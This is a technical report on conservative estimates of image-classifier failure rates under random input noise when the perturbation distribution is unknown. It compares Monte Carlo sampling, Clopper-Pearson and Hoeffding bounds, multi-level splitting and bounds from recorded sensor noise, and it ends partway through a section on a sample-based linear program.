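# Conservative Estimates of Neural Network Failure Rates When the Perturbation Distribution Is Unknown

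## Failure probability and its dependence on the perturbation distribution

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, and engineers want to rely on them in driving, medical diagnosis and aviation. The images they receive in use are rarely as clean as those in a test set, because sensors add noise, lenses get scratched and communication links corrupt data. A small random change of this kind is called a perturbation, and it can make a network mislabel an image that it would otherwise classify correctly.

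The failure probability is the chance that a perturbation drawn from the perturbation distribution makes the classifier fail, so it depends on both the classifier and that distribution. It is usually estimated by picking a distribution, often uniform or Gaussian, and sampling from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, point out that these choices are only illustrative. In earlier work, the assessor must justify a distribution for each application, but often has no evidence for one. Several methods bound the failure probability anyway. They differ in how much they assume about the distribution, and fewer assumptions generally give a higher bound.

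### Definitions

An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and $y$ is its correct label. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so $d = 3072$. The classifier computes a score $f_j(x)$ for every label $j$ and outputs the label $h(x)$ with the highest score. A perturbation $\varepsilon$ is a list of $d$ numbers, and the classifier receives $x + \varepsilon$ in place of $x$.

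The perturbation budget is the set of perturbations that the assessor allows:

$$\mathcal{B} = \{\varepsilon : \|\varepsilon\| \le \gamma\}.$$

Most experiments measure the size $\|\varepsilon\|$ by the largest change to any single colour value. If those values run from 0 to 1, a radius of $\gamma = 8/255$ means each value can change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Let $\omega$ be a perturbation distribution that puts all its probability inside the budget. The failure probability of the classifier at $x$ is

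$$p(\omega) = \Pr_{\varepsilon \sim \omega}\,[\,h(x+\varepsilon) \neq y\,].$$

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets a failure probability as a frequency, the share of failures in an endless series of independent perturbations. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, write it as the integral of a density, which they call the input model, over the inputs on which the network fails. The set of failing perturbations is a property of the classifier, so an assessor can probe it by running the classifier. Those runs give no information about the density, which depends on the camera, the weather and the transmission line.

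Probabilistic robustness is $1 - p(\omega)$, the probability that the classification survives. To describe a whole classifier, researchers average this over inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,1 - p(\omega)\,],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs and labels and $p(\omega)$ varies with the input. The average can hide fragile images. In tests of a standard CIFAR-10 network under uniform noise of radius 8/255, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured an average robustness of 97.64%. Yet only 89.82% of the images withstood at least 99% of the perturbations, so about one image in ten failed more often than once in a hundred draws.

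Adversarial robustness asks a harsher question, namely whether any perturbation in the budget causes a failure:

$$\mathrm{AR}(x) = 1 - \sup_{\varepsilon \in \mathcal{B}} \mathbf{1}[\,h(x+\varepsilon) \neq y\,].$$

The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement inside holds and 0 otherwise. The answer for one input is 0 or 1, and the average over many inputs is the share for which no failing perturbation exists. The main reason for working with probabilities instead is Webb and colleagues' objection that a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how robust a network is once a single counterexample is found. They add that a network for detecting objects in front of a vehicle will almost certainly have counterexamples.

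Nearly all papers in the field report robustness, so a higher score means a lower failure probability. The more cautious estimate is therefore the lower score, and an upper bound on failure gives a lower bound on robustness. Denominators can also differ, so they need checking before scores are compared. Zhang and colleagues compute adversarial robustness over all test images, but compute probabilistic robustness only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise, because they see no merit in a wrong answer that stays the same under noise.

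### Too few samples, or the wrong distribution

Suppose that an assessor assumes the distribution $\omega_0$, draws $n$ perturbations from it and observes a share $\hat p_n$ of failures. The true distribution is $\omega$. The total error splits into two parts:

$$\hat p_n - p(\omega) = \underbrace{[\hat p_n - p(\omega_0)]}_{\text{sampling error}} + \underbrace{[p(\omega_0) - p(\omega)]}_{\text{distribution error}}.$$

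Increasing the sample size $n$ shrinks the sampling error towards zero but leaves the distribution error unchanged. It can even do harm, because it narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

Measurements by Zhang and colleagues let us compare the two. They tested one CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18 with standard training, under three noise distributions with the same budgets. The table gives the network's probabilistic robustness in per cent.

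| Radius of the budget | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 (8/255) | 97.64 | 96.16 | 96.04 |
| 0.08 | 76.19 | 61.88 | 60.98 |
| 0.10 | 61.65 | 44.20 | 43.24 |
| 0.12 | 47.07 | 30.60 | 29.79 |

The benchmark uses 100 draws per image, and each entry in the table averages over roughly 9,500 images. The standard error from the random draws is therefore 0.05 percentage points or less, although it would be five points for a single image that fails half the time. By comparison, the gap between uniform and Gaussian noise at radius 0.12 is 16.5 points. An assessor who assumed uniform noise when the sensor produced Laplace noise would report a failure rate of 53% when the true rate is 70%.

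At small radii, the gap between noise distributions is small in absolute terms but large relative to the failure rates. At radius 8/255, the failure rate is 2.36% under uniform noise and 3.96% under Laplace noise, a factor of 1.7. Adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately harmful perturbations, narrows the absolute gap but not this ratio. At radius 0.12, the adversarially trained network failed on 5.15% of uniform and 8.71% of Laplace perturbations, again a factor of 1.7. The three noise distributions are standard ones, and none is tailored to the classifier's weaknesses.

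### Conservative and accurate estimates

An assessor who cannot name the true distribution may still be able to rule some distributions out. The ones that remain form the admissible set $\mathcal{A}$. This way of posing the problem comes from engineering. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, separate the randomness of a system's inputs (aleatoric uncertainty) from the assessor's ignorance of the law behind that randomness (epistemic uncertainty), and describe the ignorance by a set of admissible scenarios. For a known classifier, the corresponding bound is the worst-case failure probability:

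$$p(\omega) \;\le\; \sup_{\omega' \in \mathcal{A}} p(\omega') \quad \text{for every } \omega \in \mathcal{A}.$$

The supremum is the smallest upper bound that is valid given only the information used to define $\mathcal{A}$. It is needed instead of a maximum when distributions in $\mathcal{A}$ come arbitrarily close to the worst value without reaching it.

In practice the assessor computes an estimate $\hat p$ from random data. The estimate is conservative with confidence $1 - \alpha$ if

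$$\Pr[\,\hat p \ge p(\omega)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha \quad \text{for every } \omega \in \mathcal{A}.$$

In this condition, the confidence level accounts for sampling error, and the words "for every $\omega \in \mathcal{A}$" account for distribution error. The guarantee holds only if the true distribution lies in $\mathcal{A}$, so a careless choice of admissible set can reintroduce distribution error.

Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) observe in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* that an estimate of 100% failure is conservative for every model but inaccurate for nearly all of them. They write about models that predict a number, but the remark applies equally to classifiers, for which a 100% estimate gives no information about the particular classifier being assessed.

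How tight a bound on the failure probability must be depends on the decision. The tolerances that Owhadi and colleagues list include $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for a catastrophic event in aviation and 0.05 for the collapse of a soil embankment in surface mining. A proven upper bound of 0.04 would be enough for the embankment but not for the aircraft, and a bound of 1 would be enough for neither.

### Why a budget alone gives the adversarial answer

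At a minimum, an assessor plausibly knows the budget. For example, the sensor's specification may guarantee that no colour value is off by more than $\gamma$, with nothing else on record. The admissible set then contains every distribution on $\mathcal{B}$, including point masses, each of which always yields the same perturbation.

The worst case follows at once. If some perturbation $\varepsilon^*$ in the budget causes a failure, the point mass on $\varepsilon^*$ fails with probability 1. If no such perturbation exists, every distribution fails with probability 0. Hence

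$$\sup_{\omega \text{ on } \mathcal{B}} p(\omega) = 1 - \mathrm{AR}(x),$$

and the probabilistic question has collapsed into the adversarial one. Wang and colleagues prove the equality for averages over inputs as well, provided that the distribution may vary from input to input. Owhadi and colleagues give an even simpler version: if all that one knows of a random quantity is that it lies between 0 and 1, the best upper bound on its chance of exceeding a threshold in between is 1.

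Ordinary networks lose nearly all their robustness when perturbations are chosen by an attack instead of drawn at random. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 16/255. Its robustness was 97.21% under uniform noise and 0.00% against AutoAttack, a standard suite of programs that search for failing perturbations. Each successful attack finds a failing perturbation, which proves that the worst-case failure probability for that image is 1. The network's failure probability on these images is therefore 2.8% if the noise is uniform, but the upper bound is 100% if the assessor knows only the perturbation budget.

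One could restrict the admissible set to continuous distributions, those with a density, on the grounds that no sensor repeats a perturbation exactly. Wang and colleagues identify a case in which this restriction makes the two notions differ, but it requires the failing perturbations to have measure zero, meaning that they fill no volume inside the budget. For neural networks, this condition almost never holds when failures exist.

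Define the margin as the score of the true class minus the highest other score:

$$g(\varepsilon) = f_y(x+\varepsilon) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x+\varepsilon).$$

If ties count as failures, the classifier fails when the margin $g$ is zero or less. The scores of standard networks are continuous in the input, so $g$ is also continuous. If some perturbation $\varepsilon^*$ in the budget is strictly misclassified, so that $g(\varepsilon^*) < 0$, then the margin is also negative in a small ball around $\varepsilon^*$. Part of that ball lies inside the budget and has positive volume, even if $\varepsilon^*$ is on the budget's edge. When perturbations are drawn from a density confined to this part, the classifier fails with probability 1.

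Requiring the density to be smooth, or positive everywhere in the budget, does not lower the supremum below 1 either. A smooth density can still vanish outside a small region contained in the failing region. A density that is positive everywhere can place 99.9% of the probability in the failing region and spread the rest over the whole budget, which gives a failure probability of at least 0.999, and the 99.9% can be raised arbitrarily close to 100%. The argument excludes only exact ties, since the points where $g$ equals zero may form a surface without volume.

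*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) constructs such failing regions explicitly. The method collects failing inputs with an existing attack, fits a box around them and shrinks the box until a verification program proves that the network misclassifies every point inside. For one CIFAR-10 network, it took about two minutes to find a region containing roughly $10^{573}$ distinct images. Such a region can still be a tiny fraction of the budget, so a network that fails everywhere inside it can still withstand almost all uniform noise.

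A distribution of this kind can also have an extremely high density. In 3,072 dimensions, a uniform density on a cube half as wide as the budget in each dimension is about $10^{925}$ times as high as the uniform density on the whole budget. Most engineers would reject it as a model of sensor noise, probably rightly, but they would be relying on something other than the budget, such as a belief about how far the true density can depart from a familiar one. A conservative estimate should state that belief as an additional assumption. Requiring one distribution for all images is also an additional assumption. It can lower the worst-case failure probability averaged over images, because a perturbation that causes a failure on one image may not cause one on another, but it does not change the worst case for any single image.

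### A running example

A small numerical example, calculated for this report and not taken from a published experiment, compares different states of knowledge. In it, the classifier labels an image correctly, and the image's margin under random perturbation has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, both known exactly.

The perturbation distribution affects the failure probability only through the distribution of the margin, so a problem in thousands of dimensions reduces to one about a single random number. *PROVEN* (2018), a method for certifying networks probabilistically, likewise works with the probability that a margin stays positive, comparing the true class with one other class at a time.

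If the margin is Gaussian, failure means a value at least three standard deviations below the mean:

$$\Pr[g \le 0] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0-3}{1}\right) = \Phi(-3) \approx 0.00135,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. This is about one failure in 741 perturbations, or a probabilistic robustness of 99.865%. The Gaussian shape can only be an approximation here, since a continuous margin on a bounded budget is itself bounded.

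*RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) applies essentially this calculation to real networks. Levy and Katz perturb an image at random many times, record the highest score that any wrong label receives each time, and compute the failure probability from a Gaussian fitted to those scores. For one CIFAR-10 image, the scores had mean 0.499 and standard deviation 0.059. Counting a failure only when a wrong label scored above 0.6, they estimated a failure probability of about 4%. The Gaussian assumption is the weak point. Only 1,282 of the 10,000 test images had scores that passed a normality test, and for the others Levy and Katz apply a transformation that often, though not always, makes the scores look Gaussian. The method is also designed for only a few hundred perturbations per image. In the running example, a sample of that size would often contain no value as far out as zero, so a normality test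 would provide little evidence about the tail that determines the failure probability.

The failure probability depends strongly on the shape of the margin's lower tail. If the margin keeps its mean of 3 and standard deviation of 1 but follows a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, the failure probability becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-3\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.0072$, more than five times the Gaussian value. A million draws from a perturbation distribution that produced the Gaussian margin would estimate its failure probability of 0.00135 to within about 0.00004, but they would not show that another perturbation distribution could produce the larger value. If the assessor knows only the perturbation budget, and at least one perturbation within it strictly reverses the classification, the only valid upper bound on the failure probability for this image is 1.

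## Sampling from an assumed distribution, and the number of samples needed

The simplest way to handle an unknown perturbation distribution is to assume one. The admissible set then contains a single distribution $\omega_0$, and if the assumption is right, the only remaining error is sampling error. The number of samples needed to reduce this error grows quickly as failures become rarer. Rare-event methods such as splitting are used because a good classifier may fail on fewer than one in a billion perturbations.

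### Plain Monte Carlo

Plain Monte Carlo estimates the failure probability $p = p(\omega_0)$ by $\hat p_n$, the share of failures among $n$ independent draws from $\omega_0$. Each draw requires one run of the network. The estimate is unbiased (it equals $p$ on average), and its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. As a fraction of $p$, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a relative error of 10% requires about $100/p$ draws. That is about 74,000 draws in the running example, where a Gaussian margin gives $p = 0.00135$, and a trillion for a failure probability of $10^{-10}$. Webb and colleagues considered plain Monte Carlo impractical for most real verification problems for this reason.

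The estimate $\hat p_n$ falls below the true value in roughly half of all experiments, so it is not conservative even when its standard error is small. To give a conservative estimate, the assessor has to report an upper confidence limit instead.

### Draws needed for an upper bound

The easiest case is a sample without failures. If the failure probability is $p$ or more, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent draws is at most $(1-p)^n$. An assessor who wants to claim with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the failure probability is below $p$ needs this chance to be at most $\alpha$, which gives

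$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

At 95% confidence, a bound of 0.001 takes 2,995 draws and a bound of 0.0001 takes 29,956. The requirement is close to $3/p$.

This plan works only if the classifier never fails on the sampled inputs, and even a fairly good classifier will often fail at least once. If the true failure probability is 0.0005, half the target of 0.001, the classifier has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 draws without a failure. For a 95% chance, its failure probability would have to be about 0.000017.

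The Clopper-Pearson limit extends the calculation to any number of failures. After $k$ failures in $n$ draws, the upper limit $p_U$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer failures when the failure probability is $p_U$. A larger failure probability would make so few failures less likely. The limit does not rely on a normal approximation, and it covers the true value with probability at least $1-\alpha$ for every $n$ and $p$. To show a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, an assessor needs about 4,740 draws if one of them fails and about 17,000 if ten fail.

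In the running example, 10,000 draws would produce 13 or 14 failures on average. With 14 failures the upper limit is 0.0022, and with 1,350 failures in a million draws it is 0.00141, only 5% above the true value of 0.00135. So when the distribution is known, a conservative estimate can be close to the true failure rate with enough samples. But the limit applies only to the assumed distribution. If the margin follows a Laplace distribution instead, the failure probability is 0.0072, about five times as high as the true value in the example.

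Many papers use Hoeffding's inequality in place of the exact limit. It applies to averages of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, and in its one-sided form it reads

$$\Pr[\,p \ge \hat p_n + t\,] \le e^{-2nt^2}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2t^2}$$

draws suffice for an error of at most $t$ with confidence $1-\alpha$. For $t = 0.0001$ at 95% confidence, this comes to about 150 million draws. The number is so large because the inequality must also hold for a failure probability of one half, where the variance is greatest. Rare failures have a much smaller variance, and the exact limit takes advantage of that. In the running example, about 400,000 draws bring the Clopper-Pearson limit to within 0.0001 of the observed failure rate. For a simple count of failures there is little reason to prefer Hoeffding's inequality, although it remains useful for losses that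 take values between 0 and 1.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

The limits above are valid when the assessor chooses $n$ before sampling. If the assessor instead recomputes a Clopper-Pearson limit after every draw and stops as soon as it falls below the target, the limit has many chances to fall below the target by luck, so the real error rate exceeds $\alpha$. However, a fixed $n$ wastes samples when a classifier fails often, since a few dozen draws are enough to detect one that fails on half of all perturbations.

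Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, addressed this problem with an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error of the estimate stays within

$$t(n) = \sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1} n + 1) + \tfrac{1}{1.8}\ln(24/\alpha)}{n}}$$

at whatever moment the sampling stops, even if the data determine that moment. The user sets a tolerance $\tau$ for the failure probability. After each batch of draws, the program computes the failure share $\hat p_n$. It certifies the image if $\hat p_n + t(n) \le \tau$, rejects it if $\hat p_n - t(n) > \tau$, and otherwise draws more perturbations, up to a cap.

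The program counts a perturbation as a failure if it changes any label's score by at least half the gap between the two highest scores on the clean image. If every score changes by less than that, the predicted label stays the same. The count is therefore conservative, because it includes every perturbation that changes the predicted label and some that do not.

Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend set the tolerance at 5% and tested rotations, shifts, changes of scale and colour, and blurring. They found that a higher confidence level requires few extra draws, because the number of draws depends on $\alpha$ only through a logarithm. For a ResNet-18 with standard training, the program certified 67.1% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images against changes of scale at confidence $1-10^{-4}$, and 63.3% at $1-10^{-30}$. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the program used an average of 2,420 to 9,950 draws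 per image at confidence $1-10^{-10}$, depending on the network and the perturbation. In a CIFAR-10 test with 500 images, 14 reached the cap of 10,000 draws without a verdict.

Tighter tolerances require far more draws. The following table, calculated from the formulas above, gives the number needed at 95% confidence when no failure occurs.

| Bound on the failure probability | Exact limit | Hoeffding, fixed $n$ | Hoeffding, adaptive stopping |
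|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 | 2,430 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.5 million | 6.5 million |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 150 million | 665 million |

At a tolerance of 5%, the adaptive rule needs a few thousand draws, which is practical, and being able to stop early on bad images may justify them. For a bound near the running example's 0.00135, the rule would need millions of draws, so a fixed sample with an exact limit is better there.

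### Multi-level splitting

Even the exact limit needs about $3/p$ draws, which is out of reach for a failure probability of $10^{-10}$. Webb and colleagues turned to multi-level splitting, a technique that physicists developed around 1950 to estimate how often particles pass through a shield. It replaces one rare event with a series of fairly common ones. For a classifier, these events are successively lower values of the margin $g$. Take levels $\infty = L_0 > L_1 > \dots > L_K = 0$. A perturbation can only bring the margin down to zero if it also brings it below all the earlier levels, so

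$$p(\omega_0) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr[\,g \le L_k \mid g \le L_{k-1}\,].$$

If the levels are close enough together, each factor is large enough to estimate from a moderate sample. The algorithm chooses the levels as it runs:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from $\omega_0$ and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen share $\rho$ of the sample, for example 10%, has a margin at or below it. If that level would be negative, set it to zero. Record the share of the sample at or below the level.
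3. Discard the rest of the sample and refill it to $N$ with random copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy through $M$ small random steps. Undo any step that leaves the perturbation budget or lifts the margin above the current level.
5. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

The copies are identical at first. The random steps spread them out over the region below the current level, so that the sample again resembles independent draws from that region. The acceptance rule in step 4 applies when $\omega_0$ is uniform. For other distributions, the general rule, Metropolis-Hastings, also compares the densities before and after the step.

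In the running example with $\rho = 0.1$, the first level would be a margin of about 1.72, with one perturbation in ten falling below it. The second would be about 0.67, with one in a hundred falling below it. The third would be negative, so the algorithm sets it to zero, and about 13.5% of the current sample falls in the failure region. The product of the three fractions is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.135 = 0.00135$.

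If a network had no failures in its budget, the algorithm would run forever, because the levels would approach some positive margin without reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore made the program return zero once the running product falls below a cut-off $P_{\min}$.

The method needs roughly $N \times M \times K$ runs of the network. With 10,000 samples and 1,000 steps, settings that Webb and colleagues used often, each level takes ten million runs. That would be wasteful in the running example, where plain Monte Carlo achieves a 10% error with 74,000 runs. The method needs fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo when the failure probability is much smaller. If the samples at each level were independent, the squared relative error would be about $K(1-\rho)/(\rho N)$. For a failure probability of $10^{-10}$, this gives ten levels, 100 million runs and an error of just under 10%, whereas plain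 Monte Carlo needs a trillion runs for the same accuracy.

### What the splitting experiments found

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six inputs whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already settled 500 properties and shown that the network could violate 172 of them. They assumed a uniform distribution over the permitted inputs. Splitting found a violation for each of the 172 and returned zero for the other 328. Plain Monte Carlo with ten billion draws per property missed the eight rarest violations. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain Monte Carlo.

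They then tested images, with uniform noise on every pixel. For fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), a splitting estimate took a few minutes and a plain estimate with five billion draws took about twenty. On MNIST, 250 random steps per level were accurate enough, but CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more. For a network with about two million parameters, trained on the hundred-class version of CIFAR, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes and agreed with plain estimates that took an hour.

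The agreement is reassuring, but it can only be checked against plain estimates, which fail where splitting is most needed. In the collision test, the detailed comparison covered only violation probabilities above about $10^{-6.5}$. Within that range, Webb and colleagues saw bias when they kept a larger share of the sample at each level, and more random steps reduced it. In theory, the estimate is unbiased if each level's sample comes exactly from the right distribution, but a finite number of steps does not ensure this.

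Their estimates also have no confidence limit. The error bars show the spread over 30 repeated runs, and if every run misses the same isolated region of failures, the spread is small and the estimate is too low. A result of zero likewise means only that the running product fell below $P_{\min}$. It doesn't establish with any stated confidence that the failure probability is that small. A positive result does prove that failures exist, because the program has found at least one failing perturbation.

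### A splitting test with a stated error rate

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) modified splitting so that its error rate could be calculated. The user chooses a critical failure probability $p_c$, and the test certifies the classifier only if the evidence suggests that the true failure probability is below $p_c$.

The test keeps a small set of $N$ perturbations. In every round it removes the one with the largest margin and replaces it with a new draw from $\omega_0$ that is closer to failure. If each replacement is an independent draw from exactly the right region, the logarithm of the remaining probability falls in each round by a random amount with mean $1/N$. The number of rounds that the set can complete before all its members fail then follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. The test certifies the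 classifier if this has not happened within $m$ rounds. For any classifier with $p \ge p_c$, the chance of a wrong certificate is therefore at most

$$\Pr\big[\,\mathrm{Poisson}\big(N \ln(1/p_c)\big) \ge m\,\big],$$

and the program picks $m$ to bring this down to $\alpha$. For $p_c = 10^{-10}$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $N = 2$, it needs 64 rounds. With 40 random steps per replacement, that is about 2,600 runs of the network. A plain sample without failures would have to contain 46 billion draws to support the same claim. The cost of the test grows with $\ln(1/p_c)$, while that of plain sampling grows with $1/p_c$.

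The guarantee is non-asymptotic in the size of the set, so it holds even for $N = 2$. However, a small set makes the test less likely to certify good classifiers. With these settings, a classifier would need a failure probability of around $10^{-17}$ to pass 95% of the time, although the certificate is only for $10^{-10}$.

The guarantee also assumes perfect replacements. In practice, the program copies one of the surviving perturbations and moves it at random, as in ordinary splitting. Tit and colleagues prove that the error rate converges exponentially fast to the calculated one as the number of random steps grows, but they do not bound the remaining discrepancy for the 20 or 40 steps they used. With $N = 2$ there is only one survivor to copy, so too little movement leaves the two perturbations dependent.

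An experiment by Tit and colleagues gives reason to take this seriously. They compared the test with an exact verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, using $p_c = 10^{-50}$. The test certified all 107 cases that the verifier had certified, but also nine that the verifier had rejected. They attribute the nine to $p_c$ not being low enough, which implies that the failing regions had a probability below $10^{-50}$. The networks have only five inputs, so under a uniform distribution a cube with that probability would span a ten-billionth of each input's range. It seems at least as plausible that the random steps failed to reach some larger region. Ten repeated runs gave identical decisions, as would be expected under either explanation.

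The test is fast. On ImageNet, with $p_c = 10^{-15}$ and uniform noise of radius 0.02, it certified 81 of 100 images for a ResNet-50 and used about 1,500 network runs per image. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) later added information about the network's gradients, which black-box methods do not use.

Unlike the splitting estimates of Webb and colleagues, the 2021 splitting certificate has a stated error rate, which is strictly valid only for perfect replacements. When the 2021 test does not issue a certificate, it returns a rough estimate of the failure probability without a confidence limit. An assessor who needs an unconditional confidence limit and can draw enough samples should use plain sampling with Clopper-Pearson.

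### How much the assumed distribution matters

All these sample sizes are based on the assumption that perturbations follow $\omega_0$. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2021), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argued that an assessor does not need to know the distribution precisely, because robustness to random noise carries over well from one distribution to another.

Their evidence comes from small networks with a single hidden layer, trained on MNIST images. One network was trained with Cauchy noise, which has very heavy tails, four with uniform noise of different radii, and one without noise. They then measured each network's average failure rate under uniform noise with radii from 0.001 to 0.7, and averaged the results over five runs. The network trained with Cauchy noise performed decently, although its training included no uniform noise.

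This result about training suggests that a network trained to withstand one kind of noise will tolerate another, which is useful to an engineer choosing training data. It does not justify using a failure probability measured under one distribution as a bound for another. The experiment also covers only one change of shape, from a heavy-tailed distribution in training to a bounded one in testing. It does not cover the more dangerous reverse case, in which an assessor assumes uniform noise and the actual noise is heavy-tailed.

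CIFAR-10 results from Wang, Webb and Rainforth show that the carry-over has limits. A network trained with uniform noise of radius 8/255 classified 92.4% of test images correctly under the same noise, but only 76.0% when the radius was about three times as large. A network trained at the larger radius classified 89.9% correctly at that radius. They therefore recommend a training distribution that covers every perturbation of concern and has more variance than the engineer expects in use. Webb and colleagues had seen a related effect on MNIST. As they trained a network to withstand perturbations of up to 0.1, its robustness at radius 0.2 improved, but its robustness at radius 0.3 began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

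Wang, Webb and Rainforth found that one perturbation per image is enough to estimate the average failure rate over a large test set, because errors on individual images cancel out. If the images are a random sample, each pair of image and perturbation is an independent trial, and the Clopper-Pearson limit applies to the average but not to any particular image. An appendix to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* shows how much failure rates vary between images. The network trained on noise and an adversarially trained one each withstood practically all the uniform noise on more than 80% of CIFAR-10 test images. The adversarially trained network failed on nearly all perturbations of most remaining images, whereas the noise-trained network often failed on only some of them. An image on which a network fails only some of the time has sizeable regions of both success and failure,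 so a different distribution could raise or lower its failure probability.

Recent work compares networks more systematically but still starts from a stated distribution. *PRBench*, a benchmark released by Zhang and colleagues in November 2025, covers 229 trained models, seven datasets and ten architectures. In most cases, adversarial training improved probabilistic robustness more than methods designed to improve it, though those methods tended to preserve accuracy on clean images better. In 2021, Wang, Webb and Rainforth had found that networks trained on noise did three to four points better under random noise than adversarially trained ones. The results may disagree partly because the 2021 figures count mistakes on clean images as failures, while the benchmark excludes images that the network misclassifies without noise. In the 2021 experiment, the adversarially trained network was correct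 on 88.1% of images both without noise and under noise of radius 8/255, so its deficit at that radius came entirely from mistakes on clean images.

The benchmark defines probabilistic robustness for a given perturbation distribution, and its noise-based training uses uniform, Gaussian and Laplace distributions. Testing under several distributions reveals differences, such as the factor of 1.7 between uniform and Laplace noise, but a fourth distribution could still give a higher failure rate than the three tested. Zhao's overview lists fifteen papers, with estimators ranging from splitting to Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds, and it also defines robustness for a specified distribution.

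Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, define a measure of robustness that assumes Gaussian noise. They call a network $\theta$-robust if its mean squared error under this noise is at most $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and they estimate the smallest such $\theta$ by Monte Carlo. For classifiers they replace the squared error with the Brier score, which compares the predicted class probabilities with the correct label, so $\theta$ does not bound the chance of a misclassification. They vary the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which shows how performance declines as the noise grows, but they use only Gaussian noise.

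## Bounds from recorded perturbations

Engineers can often record a sensor's noise even when they cannot write down its distribution. For example, they can collect a few thousand real perturbations by photographing a still scene repeatedly with the same camera. The assessor then no longer has to assume a distribution $\omega_0$, because the sample $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ comes from the true distribution $\omega$.

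With only a perturbation budget, an admissible set that contains every distribution usually gives an upper bound of 1 on the failure rate. Recorded perturbations allow a smaller upper bound without restricting the set, because a distribution that made the classifier fail often would also produce many failures in the recording.

### Why the binomial limit remains valid

The assessor adds each recorded perturbation to the clean image, runs the classifier and notes whether it fails. Each run fails with probability $p(\omega)$, whatever the shape of $\omega$. If the recordings are independent, the number of failures is binomial with parameters $n$ and $p(\omega)$, which is all the Clopper-Pearson limit requires. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which concerns tampered training data, gives the limit under the same conditions of independent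 trials with a common probability.

In the running example, the true failure probability is 0.00135, so 3,000 recorded perturbations would produce about four failures. Four failures give a 95% upper limit of 0.00305, a little more than twice the true value. About 96% of recordings of this size would contain between one and eight failures, giving upper limits between 0.0016 and 0.0048.

If $\omega$ gave the margin a Laplace distribution instead, the failure probability would be 0.0072. A typical recording would then contain about 22 failures, and the limit would rise to 0.0105. The assessor could calculate this limit without knowing that the distribution had heavier tails.

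The main drawback is the number of recordings needed. An assessor with a formula for the perturbation distribution can simulate a million perturbations, but recording a million takes time. Multi-level splitting does not help, because its random steps require the density of $\omega$ or some other way to generate new perturbations. Bounding the failure rate by $p$ at 95% confidence therefore takes at least about $3/p$ recordings.

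The same recording can be used for many images. Each image's bound is valid on its own, but the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of images. For 1,000 bounds to all hold with 95% confidence, the assessor can compute each one at 99.995%. The bound after 3,000 draws without a failure then rises from 0.0010 to 0.0033. The recording must also be separate from any noise used to train or tune the classifier, since a network fitted to particular perturbations may fail less often on them than on new ones.

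### Anderson and Sojoudi's linear program

Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples*, treat the problem as one of optimisation. They pick one wrong label $j$ and consider its score difference from the correct label, $g_j(\varepsilon) = f_y(x+\varepsilon) - f_j(x+\varepsilon)$. For a tolerated failure probability $\tau$, they look for the highest level that this difference reaches with probability at least $1-\tau$:

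$$\max_r \; r \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\varepsilon\sim\omega}[\,g_j(\varepsilon) \ge r\,] \ge 1-\tau.$$

A condition that must hold with a given probability is a chance constraint. If the solution is zero or more, label $j$ overtakes the correct label with probability at most $\tau$. Checking the constraint exactly requires $\omega$, and even with a known $\omega$ the problem is generally non-convex, which makes it hard to solve. Anderson and Sojoudi therefore replace the chance constraint with one ordinary constraint per sample:

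$$\max_r \; r \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(\varepsilon_i) \ge r \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

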